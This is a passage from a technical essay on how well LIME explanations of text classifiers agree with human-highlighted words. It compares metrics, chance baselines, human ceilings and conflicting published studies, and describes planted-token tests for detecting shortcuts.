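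Mersha and colleagues defend the strict rule by pointing to fields such as healthcare, where misreading an explanation could do serious harm. Order can matter in those fields, but a measure that gives 0 when one word is out of place captures it poorly. Counting pairs would penalise the same error less. Scores under the strict rule also aren't directly comparable with standard MAP scores, and the rule can't be applied to ordinary highlights, which have no order.

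"IoU-F1" has even more meanings. DeYoung and colleagues work with spans, which are unbroken runs of words. They count a predicted span as correct if its IoU with a marked span is more than 0.5, and compute F1 from the number of correct spans. In the film review, LIME's top three words form three one-word spans, and the reader marked two spans, "not interesting" and "drags". Only "drags" counts as correct, since "not" has an IoU of exactly 0.5 with "not interesting". Precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and the F1 is 0.4. If an IoU of exactly 0.5 were enough, the F1 would be 0.8. Span measures suit human annotations because people tend to mark phrases, but they penalize LIME because it scores words separately.

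Muscato and colleagues describe the threshold version in their main text, but their appendix defines IoU-F1 as 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). For a single text, this formula equals token F1, which is 0.67 in the example. They probably used the threshold version, because their IoU-F1 and token F1 results differ. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* uses no threshold and takes the largest overlap for each span.

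In *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026), IoU-F1 is the plain IoU after keeping every token whose score is at or above the median. For the film review, this keeps seven words, two of which the reader marked, so the score is 2/8, or 0.25. Because this rule always keeps at least half the text, even a perfect ranking can't score above 0.4 if a person marked a fifth of the words.

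### The chance level

An IoU of 0.25 could be good or bad, depending on what an explainer would get by picking words at random. Suppose a person marks a share p of a text's n words, and the explainer picks the same number at random. On average she will have marked a share p of the picked words, so the overlap is p × pn = p²n. The two lists together contain 2pn words, minus the overlap, which would otherwise count twice. The expected score is roughly

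IoU by chance ≈ p²n / (2pn − p²n) = p / (2 − p)

If the explainer picks a different share q, the formula becomes pq / (p + q − pq). Both formulas are approximations, because the average of a ratio differs from the ratio of the averages. In the 14-word review with three words marked, the formula gives 0.12 and the exact average is 0.14. The gap shrinks as texts get longer.

Token F1 has a chance level of p when both lists are the same length. For average precision with m marked words, the exact value is

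AP by chance = (1/n) × [h + (m − 1)(n − h)/(n − 1)], where h = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n

The score expected by chance is close to p in a long text but can be much higher in a short one. For "not good film" it is 0.81, so the score of 0.83 in the earlier table is hardly better than chance.

The next table applies these formulas to texts of average length, using the counts that Atanasova and colleagues give for three datasets.

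| Dataset | Share marked | IoU by chance | Token F1 by chance | Average precision by chance | ROC-AUC by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | 7% | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.5 |
| e-SNLI | 19% | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.5 |
| Tweet Sentiment Extraction | 49% | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.5 |

A token F1 of 0.4 would be about six times the chance level on Movie Reviews but below it on the tweets.

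Measuring the chance level is safer than relying on a formula. DeYoung and colleagues gave words random scores, ran those scores through the same code as the explanations and averaged ten runs. The precision-recall AUC was 0.357 on e-SNLI and 0.594 on CoS-E, higher than the formula gives for texts of average length. Variation in text length, variation in the number of marked words and the way the code computes the area may each explain part of the difference. Shuffling an explainer's own weights within each text is better than using random scores because it preserves tied weights.

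Beating chance is easy because people mostly mark content words. A list that left out words such as "the" and "is" would probably beat random picks without any information about the classifier. Including such a list as a second baseline would show how much of the agreement depends on the explanation.

### The human ceiling

The upper end of the scale also needs a reference point, because annotators don't fully agree. Researchers usually get one by scoring one annotator against another with the same measure they use for the explainer.

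The second reader of the film review marked the same words as the first, plus "the" and "ending", which gives the two readers an IoU of 0.6. LIME's top three words have an IoU of 0.5 with the first reader and 0.33 with the second, an average of 0.42. Random lists of three words would average about 0.15. LIME's average is therefore about 60% of the way from chance to the readers' agreement with each other, which is more informative than the 0.42 alone.

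"Ceiling" is a slightly misleading word because an explainer can score above it. The list of three words that both readers marked does so, with an average of 0.8. An explainer that finds the words most people agree on may match a typical annotator better than another annotator would, without being any better at giving reasons.

The comparison works less well for ranking measures, because highlights record only whether each word was marked. If the second reader's marks are used as scores, her five words tie for first place, and her average precision against the first reader is 0.6. LIME's is 0.74, even though she marked every word the first reader did and LIME ranked "interesting" next to last. LIME scores higher because it can rank "drags" and "not" above all the other words. A fair human ceiling for average precision would require people to rank or grade their words. With ordinary highlights,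 IoU or token F1 is a better measure for estimating that ceiling.

Published ceilings vary by dataset. Muscato and colleagues found that annotators had an average IoU of 0.67 with each other on a Portuguese hate speech dataset, nearly twice the 0.35 on HateXplain. For CoS-E, DeYoung and colleagues compared their team's new annotations with the existing highlights and got a token F1 of 0.65, equivalent to an IoU of roughly 0.49. Their F1 of 0.80 for e-SNLI is less useful as a ceiling because it has the same upward bias as their kappas. Leaving each annotator's own marks out of the majority vote avoids this bias.

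Studies that collect their own highlights need enough texts marked by more than one person. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, four people marked eight texts per dataset, but only three of those texts were common to all four, too few for a reliable ceiling on agreement. Mersha and colleagues had three experts annotate 100 texts from each of two datasets but don't report how well the experts agreed.

### What to report

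An agreement score is hard to interpret without seven other pieces of information. The table lists them, with the e-SNLI test by Heyen and colleagues as an example.

| What to state | Heyen and colleagues on e-SNLI |
|---|---|
| Explained class | the predicted class |
| Signed or absolute weights | not stated |
| Number of words | 19% of each text, the annotators' average |
| Exact metric | IoU of tokens, averaged over texts |
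| Chance level | not stated, about 0.1 by the formula |
| Human ceiling | not stated, at most about 0.67 from DeYoung and colleagues' F1 |
| Selection of inputs | 100 test texts, including wrong predictions |

The selection of inputs is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear in any formula. Mihaila and colleagues kept only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly. This ensures that the highlights support the predicted class and avoids the problem with wrong predictions, but it also excludes the errors that people may most want explained. They also left out grammatically acceptable sentences and normal posts because they considered explanations most useful for grammatical errors and hate speech. Their scores therefore describe LIME on selected classes, and a study that includes every class could get a different result with the same explainer and formula.

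## What published comparisons found and why they conflict

Published scores for LIME's agreement with people range from 0.09 to 0.97. One study ranks LIME first among six explanation methods, another ranks it behind the gradient methods, and a third ranks it last on two of three datasets. Differences in metrics, annotators and texts explain much of this conflict. They don't fully explain the near-perfect scores or the scores far below chance, which may both come from details of procedure.

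### Near-perfect agreement with three experts

Mersha and colleagues reported the highest scores. They adapted five language models to classify sentiment in IMDB film reviews and tweets, and three machine-learning experts ranked the important words in 100 texts from each dataset. The table shows how well LIME and SHAP agreed with the experts under the exact-position rule, which counts a word only if the explainer and the expert gave it the same rank.

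| Network | LIME, IMDB | SHAP, IMDB | LIME, tweets | SHAP, tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyBERT | 0.8774 | 0.4135 | 0.7566 | 0.5231 |
| BERT-base | 0.6981 | 0.4354 | 0.4689 | 0.5728 |
| BERT-large | 0.8903 | 0.5012 | 0.8023 | 0.6002 |
| XLM-R large | 0.9445 | 0.5634 | 0.8869 | 0.6894 |
| DeBERTa-xlarge | 0.9685 | 0.6625 | 0.9118 | 0.7254 |

TinyBERT is a small version of BERT, XLM-R is a multilingual relative, and DeBERTa is a later design in the same family. LIME scored higher than SHAP in nine of the ten comparisons, all except tweets with BERT-base. Mersha and colleagues write that LIME's agreement improves as models become more complex, but on both datasets it was lower with BERT-base than with the much smaller TinyBERT. The choice of texts can hardly explain the drop of 0.29 on tweets, because an average of 100 scores between 0 and 1 has a standard error of at most 0.05. Something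 about BERT-base, or about how LIME ran on it, must have lowered the score.

The scores at the top are surprisingly high for such a strict rule. Suppose that every list had five words, as in the paper's worked example. The best imperfect list then has the first four words right and the last one wrong, which scores 0.8. If a share f of the lists match perfectly, the average can't exceed

f + 0.8 × (1 − f)

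An average of 0.9685 would therefore require LIME to reproduce an expert's five words in exactly the same order for at least 84% of the IMDB reviews. The same calculation gives 56% for the tweets. With ten-word lists, the IMDB figure would still be 69%.

If the score averages over three separate expert rankings, the experts must also have been remarkably consistent, with all three writing the same five words in the same order for more than half of the reviews. Mersha and colleagues don't report how often the experts agreed, so we can't tell whether this happened. They don't report a chance level either, but under this rule it is close to zero. Five words picked at random from a tweet of 20 different words would score about 0.02.

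LIME would also have to be consistent, because matching a fixed ranking 84% of the time requires returning the same ranking in about 71% of pairs of repeated runs. In stability tests by Zhou and colleagues, two runs on the same tumour typically shared fewer than four of five features, even ignoring their order. Those tests used tabular data and only 1,000 altered copies, so LIME may be steadier on reviews, but random sampling seems unlikely to produce identical five-word rankings that often.

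Several procedural details could produce such scores. The experts may have seen the explanations before ranking the words, or may have chosen from words an explainer had already picked out. The software may also have applied a more lenient rule than the one in the worked example. In their second paper, Mersha and colleagues count a word if it "matches human annotations", which could mean it appears anywhere in the expert's list. That would make a high score much easier to reach, especially if the experts listed many words. The experts' original lists would show which of these possibilities, if any, is right.

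Mersha and colleagues think instead that LIME agrees with people because it fits a simple approximation to each prediction, whereas gradient methods depend on the behaviour of the entire model. This doesn't explain LIME's lead over SHAP, which also explains one prediction at a time. Their account of gradient methods is also doubtful, because a gradient describes the model at a single input, while LIME's default neighbourhood includes texts with half their words missing.

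The second paper gives the same scores as the first, to four decimal places, for LIME, SHAP, layer-wise relevance propagation and attention (the weights that set how much a network draws on each token), so it is not an independent replication. Its methods differ mainly in that integrated gradients replaces two other gradient methods.

### An earlier test with ordinary highlights

Five years earlier, Atanasova and colleagues had compared LIME with other explainers, using standard average precision and the highlights that came with three datasets. They applied the explainers to BERT and two older kinds of network: a convolutional network, which detects short word patterns, and an LSTM, which reads a text word by word. They trained five copies of each network and averaged the results. The table shows some of their scores for BERT.

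| Method | e-SNLI | Movie Reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.297 | 0.079 | 0.573 |
| LIME | 0.465 | 0.127 | 0.745 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.511 | 0.168 | 0.716 |
| Occlusion | 0.537 | 0.091 | 0.710 |
| InputXGradient (L2) | 0.624 | 0.193 | 0.774 |

Occlusion blanks out one word at a time and records the change in the output. InputXGradient multiplies the numbers that represent a word by the model's gradient. The L2 version combines these products into a single score by taking the square root of the sum of their squares.

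LIME's score was six times as high on tweets as on Movie Reviews, but the score for random weights was also seven times as high. A fairer comparison is how far each method got from chance toward a perfect score. LIME covered 40% of that distance on tweets, 24% on e-SNLI and 5% on Movie Reviews, while InputXGradient covered 47%, 47% and 12%. LIME was close to the best gradient method on tweets and about half as good on the other two datasets. It led only on Movie Reviews with the convolutional network, scoring 0.125 against 0.121 for the best gradient method. Its lowest score, 0.089 on Movie Reviews with the LSTM, was barely above the 0.079 for random weights.

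These results are easy to misquote because they are in the paper's appendix. The main table gives a single average of agreement with the human highlights and four other properties, such as faithfulness and consistency. LIME has the highest average for BERT on e-SNLI, 0.809, although it agreed with the highlights less than most other methods did.

The gradient methods' lead may come partly from how each method treats signs. An L2 score is never negative, whereas LIME's weights can be. When Atanasova and colleagues averaged the products in InputXGradient, which keeps their signs, instead of taking the L2 norm, its score on e-SNLI fell from 0.624 to 0.356. They suggest that averaging smooths out the differences between words. Alternatively, people may mark some words that count against the label, which a signed ranking puts last. If so, using the absolute values of LIME's weights might have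 narrowed the gap.

Atanasova and colleagues also ran every explainer on untrained, randomly initialized networks. LIME's agreement for an untrained BERT was about the same as for random word weights, so its agreement above chance for the trained BERT must come from something BERT learned. For the LSTM on e-SNLI, the plain gradient scored 0.41 before training and 0.50 after, while random word weights scored 0.30. More than half of the gradient's final lead over random word weights was therefore already present before training. LIME rose from 0.31 to 0.43, so its final score was lower than the gradient's, but it improved more with training.

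Scores on Movie Reviews are low partly because the reviews are long. The average review has 835 tokens, and BERT can process at most 512 at a time, so some of the marked passages probably never reached the model. But LIME's score was almost the same for the convolutional network, which has no such built-in limit. The number of weights may matter more, since LIME has to estimate hundreds of them for a long review.

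The results on tweets can be roughly compared with those of the later study. With BERT-base, Mersha and colleagues found that SHAP agreed better with people than LIME did (0.573 versus 0.469), while Atanasova and colleagues found that LIME did slightly better than Shapley value sampling (0.745 versus 0.716). The scores can't be compared across the studies, because one scoring rule requires exact positions and the other doesn't. The studies may rank the methods differently because of their scoring rules, their annotators or how they estimated Shapley values.

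The film review results are even less comparable. Atanasova and colleagues use the label "IMDB" in their tables for Movie Reviews, a different collection from the 50,000 IMDB reviews in the later study. The two scores for LIME on BERT, 0.127 and 0.698, are therefore based on different reviews, annotators and formulas.

### Larger and more accurate models

Mersha and colleagues compared networks from several families, which differ in training data and design as well as size. Heyen and colleagues isolated the effect of size better by comparing four versions of one network, DeBERTaV3. They explained 100 predictions per dataset for each version. The table gives the average IoU between LIME's top words and the human highlights, along with each version's accuracy.

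| Parameters | IoU, e-SNLI | Accuracy, e-SNLI | IoU, CoS-E | Accuracy, CoS-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 million | 0.282 | 92.0% | 0.233 | 33.1% |
| 44 million | 0.259 | 92.2% | 0.231 | 33.6% |
| 86 million | 0.254 | 93.1% | 0.235 | 35.9% |
| 304 million | 0.256 | 93.2% | 0.230 | 37.8% |

Agreement barely changed on either dataset. It was above chance, which is near 0.10 for e-SNLI and 0.15 for CoS-E according to the formula. On e-SNLI, it was also far below the human ceiling of at most about 0.67.

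The test could have missed a small effect. The standard errors on e-SNLI are about 0.017, so a difference of less than 0.05 between two versions could easily be due to chance. Accuracy on e-SNLI also rose by only 1.2 percentage points from the smallest version to the largest, which makes it hard to tell whether more accurate models show better agreement.

The networks also had no training on CoS-E's questions and got about two-thirds of them wrong. Heyen and colleagues explained the predicted answer, while the highlights justify the correct one. Most of the CoS-E scores therefore compare reasons for two different answers, which probably lowers agreement at every size and could hide an improvement.

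On e-SNLI, the largest version's IoU was 0.292 when one sentence implied the other and 0.220 for neutral pairs. Most of that difference could come from how much annotators highlighted. In Carton and colleagues' counts, annotators marked close to 40% of the words in the first kind of pair and 16% in the second. With Heyen and colleagues' fixed cutoff of 19%, those shares give chance IoUs of about 0.15 and 0.10.

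Other studies give mixed evidence on whether more accurate models agree better with people. Atanasova and colleagues suggest they do, because the best explainers scored higher on BERT than on the weaker networks. LIME's results on e-SNLI don't clearly show this. BERT was much better at the task than the convolutional network, with F1 scores of 0.89 and 0.77, but LIME's agreement was nearly the same, at 0.465 and 0.466. Of these studies, only the one by Mersha and colleagues found that LIME's agreement rose substantially with model size, and it gives the least information about its annotations.

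### Hate speech

Mathew and colleagues tested LIME on HateXplain, their collection of social media posts. They took LIME's five highest-ranked tokens as its explanation, since annotators marked about five per post. The table compares LIME with attention on BERT and on a recurrent network, which processes a post word by word. "Trained on highlights" means they also trained the network's attention to match the words annotators marked.

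| Network | Token F1, LIME | Token F1, attention | Precision-recall AUC, LIME | Precision-recall AUC, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 0.386 | 0.369 | 0.650 | 0.643 |
| Recurrent, trained on highlights | 0.407 | 0.506 | 0.685 | 0.841 |
| BERT | 0.468 | 0.497 | 0.747 | 0.778 |
| BERT, trained on highlights | 0.452 | 0.411 | 0.722 | 0.626 |

LIME did about as well as attention on the networks without extra training. Selecting words at random would give a token F1 of roughly 0.2 and a precision-recall AUC of roughly 0.33, so LIME was clearly better than chance on every network.

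Training on highlights changed the attention scores a lot, but in opposite directions for the two networks. LIME's scores changed much less. This is unsurprising because LIME uses only the classifier's outputs, and the extra training hardly changed how well either network classified posts. BERT's accuracy, for example, rose from 69.0% to 69.8%. Attention scores can therefore come to match the human highlights more or less closely while the classifier's response to missing words stays much the same.

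The choice of metric also affects how networks rank. LIME's token F1 was higher on BERT than on the three other networks without extra training, but its IoU-F1 was the lowest of the four, at 0.118 compared with 0.162 to 0.167 for the others. For IoU-F1, Mathew and colleagues count a predicted span as a match only if it overlaps a marked one by more than half. BERT's top tokens may have included more of the marked words without forming the unbroken phrases that people tend to mark.

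*Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) reports that attention has the best agreement on HateXplain, with an IoU of 0.38 and a token F1 of 0.60. Mathew and colleagues had earlier reported 0.130 and 0.497 for attention on BERT on the same dataset. The newer study's overlap score is nearly three times as high, but its token F1 is only about a fifth higher. Much of the gap in overlap scores probably comes from the metric, because the newer study measures the plain proportion of overlap.

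LIME did best on BullySent, the other dataset in *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, with an IoU of 0.27 and a token F1 of 0.45. BullySent contains posts that mix Hindi and English, and the suggested reason is that deleting words captures cues in such text better than attention or gradients do. Another possible reason is that LIME weighted whole words, while the other methods often highlighted fragments of them. That can help LIME when people mark whole words, but LIME often missed parts of compound slurs that the gradient methods could pick out.

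Errors in HateXplain's labels could lower every explainer's score. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), two researchers reviewed 597 test posts on which a classifier disagreed with the dataset's label. They judged 335 of the labels problematic, about 17% of the 1,922 posts in the test set. Some posts labelled "normal" contained derogatory language about a group, and the boundary between offensive posts and hate speech was inconsistent. The reviewers looked only at disagreements, so they could not find wrong labels that the classifier had reproduced. They may also have sided too readily with the classifier, since they were checking its apparent mistakes.

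When annotators mislabel a post, they highlight words that support the wrong label. This may affect agreement less than expected, because people would often highlight the same slur whether they called the post offensive or hateful. Wrong labels can't explain why two studies of HateXplain disagree about LIME, since both used the same labels.

### Replacing words instead of deleting them

Mihaila and colleagues report far worse results for LIME than any of the studies above. They attribute these results to LIME's deletion of words, which turns a sentence into broken text unlike anything the classifier learned from. Their alternative, LIME-LLM, uses a large language model to replace the masked words, so each altered copy is still a fluent sentence.

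The procedure keeps LIME's basic design. Each mask represents a hypothesis about which words matter, and the language model writes one new text for each mask. The classifier scores these texts, and the procedure fits a linear surrogate to the scores, giving more weight to texts that share many words with the original and have a similar meaning. One prompt produces all 20 texts for an explanation, whereas LIME uses 5,000 by default.

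The language model fills the masked positions in two ways. Neutral filling removes the evidence for one label without adding evidence for the other. Boundary filling searches for replacements that move the text close to or across the line between two labels. In the invented review whose "ending drags", a neutral replacement might be "the ending arrives", used to estimate what the classifier does without the negative word. A boundary replacement might be "the ending soars", used to estimate what it does when the opinion is reversed.

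LLiMe, an earlier method, also uses a language model to write the altered texts, but it lets the model paraphrase freely. When the model rewrites "the ending drags," it might also change "the plot is not interesting." If the classifier's output changes, it is unclear which edit caused it. LIME-LLM avoids this by tying each new text to one mask.

Mihaila and colleagues tested the methods on 50 texts per dataset, using BERT-style classifiers. The table gives the ROC-AUC against the highlights, where random weights would score 0.5.

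| Method | SST-2 (sentiment) | HateXplain (hate speech) | CoLA (grammar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM had the highest score on all three datasets, but its lead over integrated gradients was small, and integrated gradients had a higher precision-recall AUC on SST-2 and HateXplain. Fifty texts are too few to reliably establish differences this small. If the scores of single texts have a standard deviation of 0.25, the average of 50 has a standard error of about 0.035. LLiMe's HateXplain result is based on even fewer texts, since the method failed on 86% of the posts, probably because safety filters blocked paraphrases of hate speech.

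Mihaila and colleagues report a 34% to 135% improvement over LIME, which exaggerates the difference. The percentages come from dividing by LIME's ROC-AUC, which was only 0.255 on CoLA. Random weights would score about 0.5, a 96% improvement by the same calculation.

The LIME-LLM paper attributes LIME's failure to deletion: removing a slur can make a post nonsensical, and when a sentence is already ungrammatical, copies with words deleted carry no information about grammar. Both concerns are reasonable, and LIME-LLM's better scores are consistent with them. But the scores could also be better because the language model supplies some of the human judgement that the test is supposed to look for.

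A language model learns from human writing, so the words it picks as neutral or opposite replacements resemble those a person would pick. Replacing "drags" with "soars" can change the meaning of a review a great deal, while replacing "the" with "this" hardly changes it. Words that people consider important would then get larger weights partly because the language model changed them more. If the masks also reflect a sensible guess about which words matter, human judgement influences the weights in a second way.

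One defense of LIME-LLM is that its weights still come from the classifier's outputs. If the classifier ignores "drags", replacing the word changes nothing and its weight should be near zero, even if the language model treats the word as important. This defense is weaker for ranking the words that the classifier does use, because the size of a weight depends on what replaced the word. A good test would be a classifier that relies on a cue no person would mention, such as "Posting" in the newsgroup example. If LIME-LLM still ranked that word first, the concern about the language model's influence would be much weaker.

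The highlights for SST-2 and CoLA raise a related concern because they also began as a language model's suggestions. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet made those suggestions, and the main LIME-LLM results use a later Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to write the replacements. The two models might treat the same words as important, which would raise the agreement.

Results with other language models give little sign that shared views inflated the main results. If they had, Claude's advantage should be larger on SST-2 and CoLA than on HateXplain, where people made the highlights. LIME-LLM scored 0.682 on SST-2, 0.659 on HateXplain and 0.544 on CoLA with Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and 0.578, 0.550 and 0.578 with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Claude did no better than Gemini on SST-2, and its lead over GPT-4.1 was larger on HateXplain than on CoLA. The choice of language model can change a score by 0.1, but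 these differences don't match where the highlights came from.

### Could LIME's signs have been reversed?

The main weakness of the deletion account is that it doesn't predict scores as low as LIME's. If broken copies carry no information, the weights should be noise, and noise scores about 0.5. LIME's score of 0.255 means it ranked marked words below unmarked ones about three times out of four. The scores hardly varied over 30 random seeds, so random sampling isn't the cause, and LIME must have systematically ranked the words in the wrong direction.

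Explaining the wrong class would do this because it reverses every sign. This may have happened here, but that is inferred from the published scores, and none of the studies found it. The error is plausible because the lime package explains class number 1 by default.

The hypothesis makes a different prediction for each dataset:

- **CoLA:** All the test sentences were unacceptable. In the standard numbering, 0 means unacceptable and 1 means acceptable, so the default would explain the wrong class every time. Reversing the signs would turn 0.255 into 0.745.
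- **SST-2:** The test texts were balanced between negative (0) and positive (1). The default would be wrong for about half of them, and the errors would roughly cancel. LIME's score of 0.510 fits this.
- **HateXplain:** The test left out normal posts. The dataset's public release lists the classes alphabetically, as hate speech, normal and offensive, which makes "normal" class 1. The default would again be wrong every time, and reversing the signs would turn 0.336 into 0.664. But if the classifier had only two classes, in the order normal and toxic, the default would be right and the hypothesis would fail here.

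If the signs were reversed, LIME's corrected scores on CoLA and HateXplain would be higher than LIME-LLM's 0.598 and 0.627, which would change the ranking of methods. On SST-2, the true score can't be recovered from the average because the average mixes correct and reversed rankings.

In an earlier study on HateXplain, Mathew and colleagues ran LIME on BERT and got a precision-recall AUC of 0.747. Mihaila and colleagues later got 0.234 with the same explainer, dataset and type of network. Differences in how the studies merged the highlights and computed the area could explain part of this gap. LIME deleted words in both studies, so deletion alone can't explain the lower score.

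Some evidence counts against the hypothesis. LLiMe also scored below 0.5 on all three datasets, including 0.439 on the balanced SST-2 texts, where reversed signs should cancel out and give a score near 0.5. With 50 texts, that score could be due to chance, or free paraphrasing could have caused it. Partition SHAP and integrated gradients both scored above 0.5, so the error would have to affect LIME but not them. This is possible because each package chooses a class in its own way.

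Deletion could also produce a genuine reversal on CoLA. In the invented sentence "The children is playing outside", a person would mark "is". Deleting it leaves "The children playing outside", which is still not a full sentence and which the classifier may score as even less acceptable. Deleting "outside" leaves the original error and changes little else. "Is" would then get a lower weight toward "unacceptable" than "outside". The same reversal is much harder to imagine for hate speech, where deleting a slur would have to make a post look more hateful.

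Separating the SST-2 scores by label would be a quick test. If LIME explained "positive" for every text, it should score well above 0.5 on positive texts and equally far below on negative ones. If deletion had destroyed the signal, both groups should score about 0.5. Rerunning LIME on the same 150 texts with the predicted class set explicitly would settle the question. Until someone does this, the scores of 0.336 and 0.255 are poor evidence that LIME agrees with people less than chance.

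### The scores side by side

The table lists LIME's results, with the chance level for each metric where the published figures allow an estimate. Apart from the two studies with extreme scores, the results are fairly consistent. LIME scores above chance wherever the chance level has been estimated, by a little on long reviews and by much more on short texts. It usually comes close to the other methods without leading them.

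| Study | Network | Task | Metric | Annotators | LIME | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mersha and colleagues | five networks | IMDB reviews | exact-position MAP | three experts | 0.70 to 0.97 | near 0 |
| Mersha and colleagues | five networks | tweet sentiment | exact-position MAP | three experts | 0.47 to 0.91 | near 0 |
| Atanasova and colleagues | BERT | e-SNLI | MAP | dataset highlights | 0.47 | 0.30 |
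| Atanasova and colleagues | BERT | Movie Reviews | MAP | dataset highlights | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Atanasova and colleagues | BERT | tweet sentiment | MAP | dataset highlights | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Heyen and colleagues | DeBERTaV3, four sizes | e-SNLI | IoU | dataset highlights | 0.25 to 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Heyen and colleagues | DeBERTaV3, four sizes | CoS-E | IoU | dataset highlights | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Mathew and colleagues | BERT | HateXplain | token F1 | two or three crowd workers per post | 0.47 | 0.2 |
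| *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* | hate speech classifier | BullySent | token F1 | human highlights | 0.45 | unknown |
| Mihaila and colleagues | BERT-style | SST-2 | ROC-AUC | language model, checked by two people | 0.51 | 0.5 |
| Mihaila and colleagues | BERT-style | HateXplain | ROC-AUC | dataset highlights | 0.34 | 0.5 |
| Mihaila and colleagues | BERT-style | CoLA | ROC-AUC | language model, checked by two people | 0.26 | 0.5 |

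## Working out what a match or a mismatch shows

An agreement score depends on which evidence the classifier uses and on whether the surrogate has found that evidence, and the score alone can't separate the two. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of ways to explain language models, notes that an unreasonable-looking explanation may point to a weakness in the model or in the explanation method. There are four possible cases:

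| | Surrogate describes the model | Surrogate misdescribes the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Model uses the words people would mark** | high agreement | usually lower agreement, because errors push marked words down the ranking |
| **Model uses other evidence** | low agreement | low or high agreement, depending on the errors |

A surrogate can therefore score high even when it poorly approximates a bad model, and an excellent surrogate can score low when the model it approximates relies on shortcuts.

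*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the choice between these cases matters. The paper compares four methods' explanations of one BERT sentiment prediction. A gradient method ranked "eastwood" highest, LIME ranked it lowest, and integrated gradients put it in the middle. Few readers would mark a name as a reason for a sentiment label, so a comparison with highlights would favour LIME. But if the classifier had learned to associate that name with good reviews, the gradient method would be right.

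### A planted word

One way to know the right answer is to plant it. Suppose someone adds the nonsense word "zorp" to the invented 14-word film review and trains a classifier that learns only that "zorp" means negative. Its probability of "negative" is 0.98 when "zorp" is present and 0.50 when it is absent, whatever the other words are. A linear surrogate can reproduce this exactly:

probability of "negative" = 0.50 + 0.48 × (1 if "zorp" is present, 0 if not)

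The surrogate's R squared is 1 at any kernel width. The reader still marks "not", "interesting" and "drags". The table compares the surrogate's explanation with a false one that gives each of her three words a weight of 0.16.

| Explanation | Finds the planted word | IoU with the reader | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate: "zorp" 0.48, all others 0 | yes | 0 | 0.46 |
| False: "not", "interesting" and "drags" 0.16 each, all others 0 | no | 1 | 1 |

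The accurate explanation scores below chance because the three marked words rank below "zorp" and tie with the other eleven. The false explanation gets a perfect score. It also gives the right output for the full review, since 0.50 + 3 × 0.16 = 0.98. Deleting "drags" shows that it is false, because it then predicts 0.82 while the classifier still gives 0.98.

### Is agreement evidence of anything?

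Atanasova and colleagues assume that explanations with high agreement are easier for users to understand because they are closer to human reasoning, but they don't treat agreement as proof of faithfulness. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, includes agreement with human expectations among its criteria because it helps people accept and interpret explanations.

Others make a stronger argument, that agreement tells us something about the surrogate. A classifier that does well on varied data probably uses real evidence, since a shortcut would fail on some of that data. People also mark real evidence. So an accurate surrogate of such a classifier should agree with people, and a surrogate that doesn't is suspect. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) criticizes agreement measures but accepts part of this argument, namely that if an image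 model focuses on the objects it classifies, a faithful explanation of it will also look right to people.

I think the weak step is inferring from a model's accuracy that it uses real evidence, because test data often contain the same shortcuts as the training data. The newsgroup classifier that relied on the word "Posting" was 94% accurate, but its accuracy fell when someone tried it on web pages.

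Jacovi and Goldberg reject both human judgement and human-provided labels as tests of faithfulness. They rule out labels because an explanation method has to work on wrong predictions too, and labels bring in people's ideas of what the model should have done. They also don't think an explanation is faithful just because it helps users perform better. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust the predictions with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would misrepresent how the model made its predictions.

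Some results from Atanasova and colleagues support treating the two properties separately. On tweets, with a convolutional network, LIME's average precision against human highlights was 0.737 and that of a gradient method (InputXGradient with the L2 norm) was 0.774, compared with 0.573 for random weights. The two methods agreed with people about equally well. The researchers then masked words in order of importance and measured the area under the network's performance curve, where a lower value means the method found words the network needed. The gradient method scored 35.9, random weights 56.5 and LIME 65.8. LIME's worse-than-random result is odd, and may reflect the masking procedure as well as LIME itself. The agreement scores did not predict the 30-point gap between the two methods.

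The simplest reply to Jacovi and Goldberg is that agreement measures a virtue separate from faithfulness. They largely accept this, since they treat being convincing and being faithful as useful for different purposes. But their later paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, argues that the person receiving an explanation wants to understand the decision, not to be persuaded that it was correct, so a system built to be convincing is designed for the wrong goal.

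Another reply is to use agreement with people's markings only to choose between equally correct explainers. Resck and colleagues quote the view that "given the same level of correctness, a higher-alignment explainer may be preferable". This seems right to me, but it requires a measure of correctness that doesn't come from those markings.

Agreement is informative when there is independent evidence that the model uses what people use, but that evidence still has to be found. A bad surrogate can look unreasonable whatever the model does, so an argument reported in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), that checking whether an explanation "looks reasonable" tests only the accuracy of the model, goes too far.

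### Telling the cases apart

Bastings and colleagues turned the planted word into a full test. They took a real dataset, sampled texts from it, inserted special tokens at random positions and set each label to whatever the tokens dictated, ignoring the text's own sentiment. These extra texts made the dataset 20% larger. They then trained a classifier on the mixture and checked two things before looking at any explanation:

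- The classifier should be almost perfect on new texts with planted tokens. The BERT classifiers scored at least 99.7%.
- A classifier trained only on the original data should do no better than chance on those texts. All of them scored 50%, so nothing else in the texts gave the label away.

Accuracy on ordinary test texts fell by an average of 0.6 percentage points or less, so measuring it would not have revealed the shortcut. This weakens the argument that a model's accuracy shows it relies on real evidence.

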